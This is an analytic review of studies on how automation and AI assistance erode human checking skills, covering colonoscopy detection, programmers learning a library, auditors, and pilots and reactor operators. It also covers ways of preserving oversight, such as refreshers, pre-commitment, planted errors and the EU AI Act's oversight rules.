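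### Reviewing as practice

Auditing uses the abilities it is supposed to erode. An engineer who properly reviews ten changes a day gets more practice at reconstructing and predicting a system's state than a pilot who watches a map display across the Atlantic. This is the strongest objection to the argument because, if it is right, automation does not take the practice away.

This holds only if people actually do the reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied changes that programmers and AI agents had proposed on GitHub, a site where people share and review code. Most of the AI-written changes received no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing that did take place, and people often took part by steering an agent instead of evaluating the change themselves. Companies that handle payments probably have stricter rules than many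 projects on GitHub, but requiring a person to click "approve" doesn't ensure that anyone traces what happens when a reply is lost.

Without feedback, regular reviewing might also hold the engineer's skill steady at a lower level than she started with, as happened to the students who regularly practiced with the slide rule but weren't told which answers were wrong. She would probably keep more of her skill if she worked out what a change should do before reading the agent's summary or the checker's result.

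The audit argument is therefore weak for someone who reviews each change in full without a machine's verdict to rely on. It is much stronger for someone who only glances at work an automated checker has already passed, and people are more tempted to glance when the checker is better.

### Would a second machine do?

The shop could also buy a second automated checker and worry less about its engineer. By Gan and Gan's formula, the organisation with the strongest checker finds 21.5% of errors when that checker first fails. A second, independent checker that kept working would raise this to about 53% if it were as good as the weakest of the three checkers, and to about 84% if it were as good as the middle one. This assumes the organisation would keep the same human skill as before, though under the model it would have a reason to cut that skill further.

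The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Gan and Gan warn that a reviewer and a second model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. If the bank's instructions wrongly say that a request without a reply never results in a charge, both checkers could pass the agent's change. The engineer might pass it too, unless she remembered a time when the instructions were wrong.

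A second check that only advises the engineer may add less than the formula suggests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had redirected their attention. A checker that could block a change by itself would avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't test one.

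A second checker could replace much of the human reserve for kinds of error on which people have tested both machines separately. It helps less when the work changes and both checkers become unreliable without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan suggest catching this by regularly scoring a checker on fresh cases from current work, including some with deliberately planted errors. That requires someone who knows the right answers and thinks to include errors such as a lost reply.

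## What do studies of people working with AI show?

Most of the evidence on fading judgment comes from pilots. More recently, researchers have tested doctors, programmers and members of the public who use AI. The researchers usually take the AI away and compare people's results with their own earlier results or with those of people who never had it.

People may perform poorly without the AI for several reasons. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them: *deskilling*, in which a skill decays; *never-skilling*, in which people fail to acquire an ability they should have acquired; and *mis-skilling*, in which they acquire a flawed ability that looks like real learning. People may also have kept the ability but be trying less hard, and a test score alone can't rule that out.

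### Finding polyps without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the bowel wall for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that might be a growth.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors did 795 of these before and 648 after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points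 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were comparable, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would have found before.

This mainly tests how well the doctors detect anomalies without the aid. They had mastered the job long before, so a failure to learn it can't explain the result. They had either lost some skill or begun to search less carefully.

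But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports the objection that patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Such differences can change detection rates a great deal. In a Norwegian trial described by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found larger polyps in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease.

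After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before the software arrived. The unadjusted figure is about 0.73, so the adjustment made the drop slightly larger. That counts against the objection, but only for the differences they measured. Nobody assigned patients at random to a colonoscopy with or without the software. If the centres tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

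The doctors may also have been busier, and a hurried doctor may inspect the bowel less thoroughly. The 648 later procedures don't include those done with the software. If the doctors did more than 147 procedures with the software in the same three months, their total workload went up.

Another objection is that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Detection depends partly on patience and good camera handling, as well as on recognising a growth when it appears on the screen. Shorter withdrawals would make lower effort a likely explanation, while unchanged withdrawal times would make it more likely that doctors had become worse at noticing growths.

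Critics also point out that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This does weaken the case for skill loss, but advanced growths are less common, so a study of this size could easily miss a drop in how often doctors found them.

The doctors may have changed how they looked at the screen. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the detection software was running. A doctor who carried that habit into unassisted procedures would miss growths they could still recognise if they looked straight at them.

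### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They did 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

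| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after its removal than before its introduction.

The less experienced doctors' final detection rate was higher than their first, but this apparent improvement disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each procedure. Three of the seven had been among the weaker detectors from the start, and they did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase.

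The trial conflicts with the Polish study less directly than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. So the trial only just rules out a drop as large as the adjusted Polish figure, and it doesn't rule out a drop of five points.

Pedersen and colleagues also tested the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, ending once the software is gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than the slow decay seen in the retention experiments. But the experienced doctors did an average of 174 colonoscopies each after the removal, which gave them plenty of practice to regain any lost skill, and an average over the whole phase would hide a bad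 first week.

The experienced doctors may have had little reason to lose skill. They found no more polyps with the software than without it, and some doctors disliked its sound signal, so they may have largely ignored it and kept practising the search themselves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions an earlier pragmatic trial that also found no benefit from this kind of software.

The less experienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first. Without the software, they might have improved over that time through ordinary learning, so the software could have done some harm even if their scores stayed the same.

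Other results are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates held steady after the software arrived, and the doctors who were already good at detection continued to improve. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with the software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study had only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

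AI can also harm people's judgment by misleading them. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which medical students saw misleading AI-written explanations. Their diagnoses became less accurate than without any explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Tsim and colleagues classify this as mis-skilling, and it also resembles automation bias because the students went wrong by following the AI.

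### Learning a programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious interest in an unfavourable result.

The 52 programmers in the study knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every second while other parts of the program kept running. The second was to write code that fetched records and handled any that were missing.

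Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone could search the web. All participants then took a quiz without AI that covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and explaining errors in code).

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 in the summary. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but the study had so few participants that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

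The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin plot these scores without giving the figures and did not plan the comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive.

Debugging combines anomaly detection with diagnosis. At least one of the code-reading questions tested prediction by asking people to work out from a piece of code when each task would start and finish. Prediction therefore seems to have suffered less than diagnosis. That resembles the pilot studies, in which the 747 pilots often failed to follow up a faulty instrument and the Honeywell pilots' prediction held up fairly well. But the programmers were learning these skills for the first time, so the cause is probably different.

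The most likely cause is practice. Both groups read a lot of code during the tasks, but the programmers without AI ran into more errors, with a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and to fix them people had to learn the concepts that the quiz tested. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, only two had worked without AI.

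Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
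| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who left the checking to the AI scored lowest, below even those who had it do all the writing. This result is unwelcome for anyone who hopes to keep a human auditor, but it comes from only four people. They also chose how to use the assistant, and someone who was already struggling would have asked it for more help with errors. Likewise, the two people who scored 86% may have been curious or able programmers who would have done well anyway.

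Nobody in the study knew Trio beforehand, so it shows skill that never formed rather than skill that faded. It also covered only about an hour of learning and tested people immediately afterwards. A programmer who had to use Trio every day at work would have had a reason to go back and learn it properly. Some people in the AI group said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the explanations, so lower effort seems to have contributed to the result.

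Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average. General experience evidently doesn't keep people from learning less about an unfamiliar tool when they hand the work to AI.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In one early pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use it did so anyway. Stricter instructions in the next pilot only reduced this to about 25%. For the main study, they used a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

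### Supervising a coding agent

Learning a library from a chatbot is quite different from reviewing the work of an AI agent that writes most of the code. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 (*When AI builds itself*, June 2026).

Such a figure shows how much work the AI does, but not what the engineers can still do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point about usage data in general, since companies can observe people using existing skills far more easily than forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper therefore does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

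Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers who oversee coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues took their examples of developers' shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan, from these interviews. Gan and Gan note that the developers' oversight included planning and monitoring as well as reviewing finished code, so it drew on both state reconstruction and prediction.

The interviews also show that experience in one area may not protect people from over-relying on AI in another. Mitchell and colleagues cite them when describing an experienced developer who relies too heavily on an agent while working in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a developer never learned the details of the new language, so they can't have lost that knowledge, but their long experience elsewhere might still make them overconfident.

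The interviews can't establish a loss of skill, because nobody took the agents away or scored the developers' reviews. A developer who has trouble fixing a simple error in an agent's code may never have read that code. Most programmers would have the same trouble with a stranger's code, and an hour of reading might solve it. The interviews are better evidence that developers are out of the loop and taking shortcuts than that they have become worse programmers.

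*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looks in their records for a style of practice associated with AI use. Among most users, stronger signs of this style were linked to slower growth in skill, but this was not true among users who had made the teams for two major programming competitions.

Among newcomers in the AI era who reached one of these competitions, the users who had moved furthest towards this style of practice tended to do better without AI. The paper attributes this to selection, because people who let AI replace practice rather than add to it don't qualify for competitions that prohibit AI. This is plausible, but the users chose how to practise, so weaker programmers may simply have relied on AI more. The study also measures how people solve programming problems and doesn't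 directly measure how well they check an agent's solutions.

### Fractions and reading passages

The largest experiments used much simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first two, people solved fraction problems, and in the third they answered questions about short texts. Half had an AI assistant in a sidebar, and for the fraction problems the assistant already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

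People could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying. The table covers the 1,058 people who remained after exclusions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Trial and group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, among those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
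| First fractions trial, after AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| First fractions trial, no AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Second fractions trial, after AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Second fractions trial, no AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading trial, after AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Reading trial, no AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

People who had used AI did worse in all three trials. They also skipped more problems, although in the second trial that difference could be due to chance. Skipping explains only part of the gap, because people who had used AI were also less often right on the problems they attempted.

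The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. They removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to six.

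In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or explanations. This gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves, because a similar gap appeared between two groups who had both worked unaided. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group with no assistant. The most likely reason is that those who ignored the assistant were more able or more determined, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints rather than answers.

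Ten or fifteen minutes is far too short for people to lose a skill they learned at school, so two other explanations are more likely. The people without AI had just solved 11 or 12 fraction problems, with the correct solution shown after each mistake, so they were better warmed up. The people who had used AI may have found the work more tedious after getting instant answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort.

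The trials therefore show missed practice and lower effort, not skill decay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. The researchers also had to ask participants not to use other help, and Shen and Tamkin's pilots suggest that many may have ignored the request. That could have made the gap look larger or smaller, depending on who cheated.

Liu and colleagues also cite some longer studies. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this harm. This is also evidence about learning, because the students were still acquiring the skill.

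Research on calculators suggests that relying on a tool does not always weaken skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students with calculators still have to decide what to calculate, and an AI assistant can make that decision for them. If skills weaken because people stop doing the thinking, the calculator studies give little reason to expect that people who ask AI for complete answers will keep their skills.

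People may also think less carefully while using AI. The same paper cites a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they said they did. The survey relied on people's own reports of their effort while using AI, so it didn't measure what they could do without it.

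### Accounts and audits

Accountants have used software to do parts of their thinking for much longer than programmers have. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied on such software for years and had lost the skill it automated. They describe a loop in which users become complacent, pay less attention to what the software is doing, and check its output less. Their own competence then slips, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. This can happen without the staff or their managers noticing.

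Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the situation in the claim, where experts lose a skill they once had through years of working with automation. But it is a case study that reconstructs events at one firm, with no test scores from before the software arrived. It can show how such a loss might develop, but not how common or how fast it is.

Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) compared auditors who had long used different kinds of audit software. Auditors accustomed to more restrictive software, which leaves them fewer choices about how to do the work, showed less of the knowledge that an audit depends on. The study tested what auditors know, which helps them detect anomalies because they need to know where problems tend to arise.

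The comparison doesn't show whether auditors lost knowledge or never acquired it, since those who joined a firm with restrictive software may have had little chance to learn it. Firms also differ in hiring and training. The study still suggests that the design of the software matters, as well as how much work it does. Two auditors who both use software every day could get very different amounts of practice at deciding what to look for.

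### The missing half of the comparison

None of these studies measured judgment and hands-on skill separately in the same people, so they can't show which fades first. Shen and Tamkin came near to doing so in software, where the closest thing to hands-on skill is writing code. But they left code writing out of their quiz so that small syntax errors would not affect the scores. Including it would still not have isolated hands-on skill, because writing code is largely thinking, and poor manual skill would only slow a programmer's typing.

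Colonoscopy is more promising because it requires manual skill. The Norwegian registry that Pedersen and colleagues used already records how often a doctor gets the camera to the far end of the bowel, which depends heavily on that skill. Researchers could compare changes in that figure with changes in detection after a hospital introduces AI. But the software helps only with detection, and the doctor still steers the camera in every procedure. If detection got worse and steering didn't, unequal practice would explain the difference just as well as the idea that judgment is more fragile, as it does for the 747 pilots.

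The studies are therefore more relevant to the second half of the claim, that human checking of automated systems is especially vulnerable. The evidence is strongest for learners, who can finish a task with AI but remain poor at finding errors in that kind of work. For experts who already had the skill, the evidence is mainly a disputed fall in adenoma detection and an account of one accounting firm.

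## How can the ability to check be maintained?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who lost a skill their job no longer required them to use. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators keep some skills in use by making recent practice a condition of the job.

### Landings and shifts

American rules require airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days. This keeps them in practice at handling the aircraft, but they can meet the requirement for years without navigating by radio beacon or working out which instrument is faulty.

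The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also concentrated on handling at first. Gan and Gan recount that in January 2013 the FAA cited a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in their ordinary flights and training. In 2016 an Inspector General found that the agency had no good way of knowing whether pilots followed this advice. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*, covers monitoring and the management of automated systems as well as manual flying, but airlines don't have to follow it.

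Flying by hand may help judgment a little, since the 747 pilots' minds wandered less when they did it. But a pilot who hand-flies a route the computer worked out still gets no practice at finding the aircraft's position.

The rules for American reactor operators are much stricter. The federal regulations in *Operators' Licenses* (eCFR, 1987) require an operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. *Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) adds that those hours must include a complete plant tour and the shift handovers.

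Working shifts alone may not do much to maintain diagnostic skill, because an operator on a quiet night might do little except watch. But shifts do help operators keep an up-to-date sense of how the plant normally behaves. Operators must also know about changes to the plant's design and procedures, which helps them keep track as its normal behavior changes.

The rest of the programme comes closer to practising judgment. Every year, operators rehearse events such as a loss of electrical power or a loss of coolant, and for a coolant loss they have to work out how fast it is leaking. Every two years, they rehearse others, including a malfunction of an automatic control system and a failure of the nuclear instruments. Their yearly operating test draws on a list of abilities that includes recognising alarms and explaining what instrument readings mean.

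| Requirement | What it mainly exercises | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Hand-eye skill | Navigation and diagnosis |
| Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Familiarity with the plant's normal behaviour | Anything a quiet shift doesn't call for |
| Rehearsal of listed abnormal events | Procedure recall, with some state reconstruction and diagnosis | Faults that aren't on the list |
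| Yearly operating test | Reading alarms and instruments, controlling the plant | Abilities outside that year's sample |

Unlike the landing rule, the reactor rules therefore cover judgment. But an operator who knows which event is coming may only be practising the procedure for it. Casner's group found that pilots handled familiar emergencies less well when they were unexpected, and the same could be true in a control room. The rehearsals most like the 747 pilots' instrument failures also happen only every two years. A plant can replace the list with an approved programme based on its own analysis of the job, which could give operators more practice at diagnosis or less.

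None of this shows how well operators retain their judgment. Plants have to keep each operator's test results until the licence is renewed, which can be six years later, so researchers might be able to follow the same people over time. Few other professions have such records.

### Half an hour in the second week

Most employers would be reluctant to require 56 hours of practice a quarter. Short refresher sessions cost much less, and *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared three kinds.

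In each of three experiments, 80 engineering students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order. In one experiment, the order was always the same. In another, the last steps depended on the temperatures of two heaters. In the third, students had to run a second, shorter sequence alongside the main one.

A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher lasting about half an hour:

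- The *practice* group started the plant four times with the manual in front of them.
- The *skill test* group started it once, alone with an experimenter, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- The *symbolic rehearsal* group did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a written sequence, but did not run the plant.

In the third week, everyone tried to start the plant without help. The table combines the group averages from the three experiments for the 226 students Frank and Kluge kept in the analysis. It shows mistakes as a share of the number a student could have made.

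| Refresher | Mistakes at the end of training | Mistakes in the third week |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 19% | 32% |
| Skill test | 22% | 49% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 20% | 48% |
| None | 21% | 61% |

Students who practised made about half as many mistakes as those who had no refresher, a gap of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. Frank and Kluge report an overall effect of ηp² = 0.15, which means that differences between the four groups accounted for about 15% of the variation in mistakes that the analysis had not attributed to other factors. Psychologists usually call an effect of that size large.

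Practice also beat the skill test, but the practice group had four attempts and a manual, while the skill-test group had one attempt and no manual. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better for the same amount of work. Frank and Kluge suggest that the skill test may be the most worthwhile because it takes less time, but they describe both as taking about half an hour.

The experiment with the two heaters is the most relevant to judgment, because students had to read the plant's condition before choosing what to do. The three refresher groups combined did not do significantly better on the main task than the group without a refresher, but they differed greatly from one another. Students who practised produced an average of 106 litres of purified gas, and those who took the skill test produced 160. The rehearsal group produced less than one litre, and the group without a refresher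 produced 19. All four groups had averaged at least 350 litres at the end of training, so even the best refresher left students far below their earlier level. Results also varied enormously within the practice and skill-test groups, so their averages are very rough.

Kluge and Frank found a similar pattern in two earlier experiments with 68 people each, reported in *Counteracting skill decay* (2014). People who ran the plant again kept their skill, while those who rehearsed it symbolically or took a knowledge test kept their knowledge but lost some of their skill.

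It seems that people should practise the task they will have to do, which for an auditor is finding errors rather than running the plant. The symbolic rehearsal did include finding errors in a written sequence, but nobody tested whether it preserved the students' ability to do this. The students were also novices, and the experiments lasted only weeks.

There is a little evidence from real workplaces. *What should I do now?* describes a study of 24 trainee chemical technicians who made fewer errors and responded faster after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. The result is encouraging, but as trainees, they may have been learning the skills rather than recovering them.

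### Guessing before looking

Refreshers take people away from their work, but an operator could also practise on the job by predicting the machine's next step before seeing it. The Boeing engineers who did this with photographs of an instrument panel kept their steering skill for three months without touching the controls.

Telling people to monitor more carefully is much less promising. Bainbridge thought sustained monitoring was close to hopeless, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice did not overcome complacency.

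The students in Frank and Kluge's experiments also had to monitor a tank by checking its level every 50 seconds while starting the plant. In the fixed-order experiment, those without a refresher made an average of 1.9 of the three checks at the end of training and 0.3 in the third week. The practice group's average fell from 1.8 to 1.2. Practice may have helped mainly by making the start-up easier, which left students more attention for the tank. When students had to run two sequences at once, refreshers made no significant difference to their monitoring.

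Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) found in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* that stress made people worse at monitoring but did not reduce the plant's output. People under pressure may keep the main job going but stop looking at everything else, and an employer who measures only output would not notice the lapse.

Unlike monitoring, predicting requires a person to produce an answer. Someone can watch a display while thinking about something else, but they can't say when the aircraft should begin its descent without working it out. A wrong prediction also gives them feedback that automation usually removes. The brief conversations in Casner's navigation experiments suggest that very little prompting may be enough.

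The engineer at the online shop could do something similar by writing down what should happen if the bank's reply goes missing before she opens the agent's change. Mitchell and colleagues propose this kind of step, which they call *pre-commitment*. The user records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the recommendation can't anchor their judgment. The written record also lets someone see later where the two differed.

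This could fail if people write something vague to get past the screen, like the Honeywell pilots who glanced at the holding pattern and said it looked right. It could also fail if the prompt mentions a lost reply, because the engineer then gets no practice at thinking of one herself. A better prompt would ask her only what could go wrong. It is unknown whether years of such predictions would preserve diagnostic skill, since the Boeing study lasted six months and tested novices.

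### Planting errors

The shop can test whether the engineer can still catch a serious fault by planting a few in her work. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors also give the engineer practice, because she can learn straight afterwards what she missed.

The shop has to count false alarms as well as misses. It also has to use new cases and know the right answers, so somebody must check that the supposedly sound changes are sound. The shop must also remove the planted faults before they reach customers.

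A test of this kind, with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes at 16 minutes each, would take one engineer about 53 hours. Ten engineers could split the cases and finish in just over five hours each, but the result would apply to the team as a whole, not to any one engineer.

Even the long test is too imprecise to detect slow decline. For an engineer who finds half of the faults, Gan and Gan put the standard error of *d′*² at about 0.8. In their simulation, one period without practice would reduce *d′*² by only 0.37. An employer could therefore tell a good reviewer from a poor one but would probably miss the start of a decline. Using 400 sound changes instead of 100 lowers the standard error of *d′* itself from 0.25 to 0.16 but adds 80 hours of reviewing.

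Testing people with and without the checker can show whether they are relying on it. Suppose the engineers find 50% of faults alone and a checker finds 80% alone, with 5% false alarms in each case. By Gan and Gan's formula, they should find about 91% together if their evidence is independent. If they find only 80% together, the engineers are adding nothing, which the employer could not tell from the joint score alone. The engineers may be accepting the checker's verdict without thinking, or they may be able to find only faults that the checker also finds.

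The biggest weakness of planted errors is that someone has to think of them. If nobody at the shop remembers that a bank's reply can go missing, nobody will plant that fault, and the engineer can pass every test and still be unable to spot it. Faults from past incidents, at the shop or at other companies, would be a good place to start.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge their staff. Reviewers who expect this would have good reason to hunt for the planted errors and neglect the rest of the change.

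### Starting with more than enough

Even if the tests show that the engineers can find just enough faults without the checker, they could find too few if it stays down for a long time, because their skill can continue to fade before new training takes effect.

In a simple calculation, Gan and Gan set the skill that the employer needs at 1. They assume that people lose 10% of their skill each period, and that training begun when the checker fails does not help until four periods later. People's existing skill therefore has to cover the decision made immediately and those made in the next three periods.

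| Periods since the checker failed | Skill left, starting from 1 | Skill left, starting from 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The general formula is:

starting skill = required skill ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

Here *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before training helps. With *q* = 0.9 and *L* = 4, the employer would need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. If training took eight periods to help, the employer would need to start with 2.09.

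The extra 37% refers to skill, not to the share of faults found. To find at least half of the faults throughout, with 5% false alarms, the engineers would need to find about 60% when the checker failed. To keep finding more than 90%, they would need to start at about 96%.

The 10% loss and the four-period delay are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out anything that might help in the meantime. Engineers who have to review without the checker get practice, which could slow or stop the loss. Trainees already partway through a course may also be ready in time. But training that starts after the failure does not help with the first four decisions, however good the course is.

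Gan and Gan suggest borrowing the structure of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the aid, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the standard. They would set the minimum by how many errors people need to catch rather than by hours worked. That seems better, since nobody knows how many hours it takes to keep a person good at diagnosis, but it makes the arrangement depend on tests that are expensive and not very precise.

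### Changing how people work with agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose some changes to the agent's software and others to how the employer organises the work. The two kinds of change address different problems.

| Proposal | How it works | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Optional advice | The reviewer decides whether and when to see the AI's answer | Automation bias and skill decay |
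| Probing questions | At important moments, the software asks something like "what evidence would change your mind?" | Automation bias |
| Review in batches | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together | Being out of the loop |
| Fewer approvals | The agent asks only about decisions that need human judgment | Fatigue |
| Rotation | People move between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it | Fatigue, and sometimes skill decay |
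| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work | Reluctance to object |

Rotation could maintain or weaken skill, depending on what work people rotate into. An engineer who spends every fourth week fixing payment software without AI practices the thinking that her reviews require. If she spends that week on customer support instead, she gets a break from the agent but goes longer without practicing on payment software.

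Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating any check that doesn't require judgment, so that reviewers can save their attention for the rest. This makes sense day to day, but over several years it could deprive reviewers of the easy cases that teach them what a normal change looks like. A team could deal with this by switching the automated checks off for a sample of its work.

The paper also suggests watching for reviewers who approve changes faster without approving fewer of them, or who spend no longer on complicated changes than on simple ones. This takes far less work than a planted-error test because the software already records the times. But an engineer may speed up because she has become better at the job, so faster reviewing makes more sense as a reason to test her than as proof that she has stopped paying attention.

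Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals. Some of the evidence they cite suggests that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. If an employer made the extra steps optional, the people who needed them most might be the first to switch them off.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Gan and Gan summarise Article 14 as requiring companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to make overseers aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to look for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

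These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Article 14 describes much of what an auditor needs, including the ability to detect anomalies and partly reconstruct the system's state. But awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

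The larger gap is in Article 26. According to Gan and Gan, the Act doesn't specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could manage if an automated part failed. A hospital might appoint an excellent radiologist to oversee its software in 2028 and keep her in the post for ten years, during which she reads hardly any scans without it. The hospital could argue that she was competent when appointed, and the articles don't require a minimum number of unaided cases or a yearly test that would show whether she still was. Regulators could fill the gap with rules like those for reactor operators, but they would first have to decide what counts as the equivalent of a shift for a radiologist.

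### Skills worth letting go

Experts work more slowly when they practise without the machine, so preserving every skill that automation displaces would be wasteful. The pilots Volz and Dorneich interviewed would give up exact calculation but not estimation. Similarly, it is probably safe for the engineer to forget the exact commands for a software library, but not that a bank's reply can go missing.

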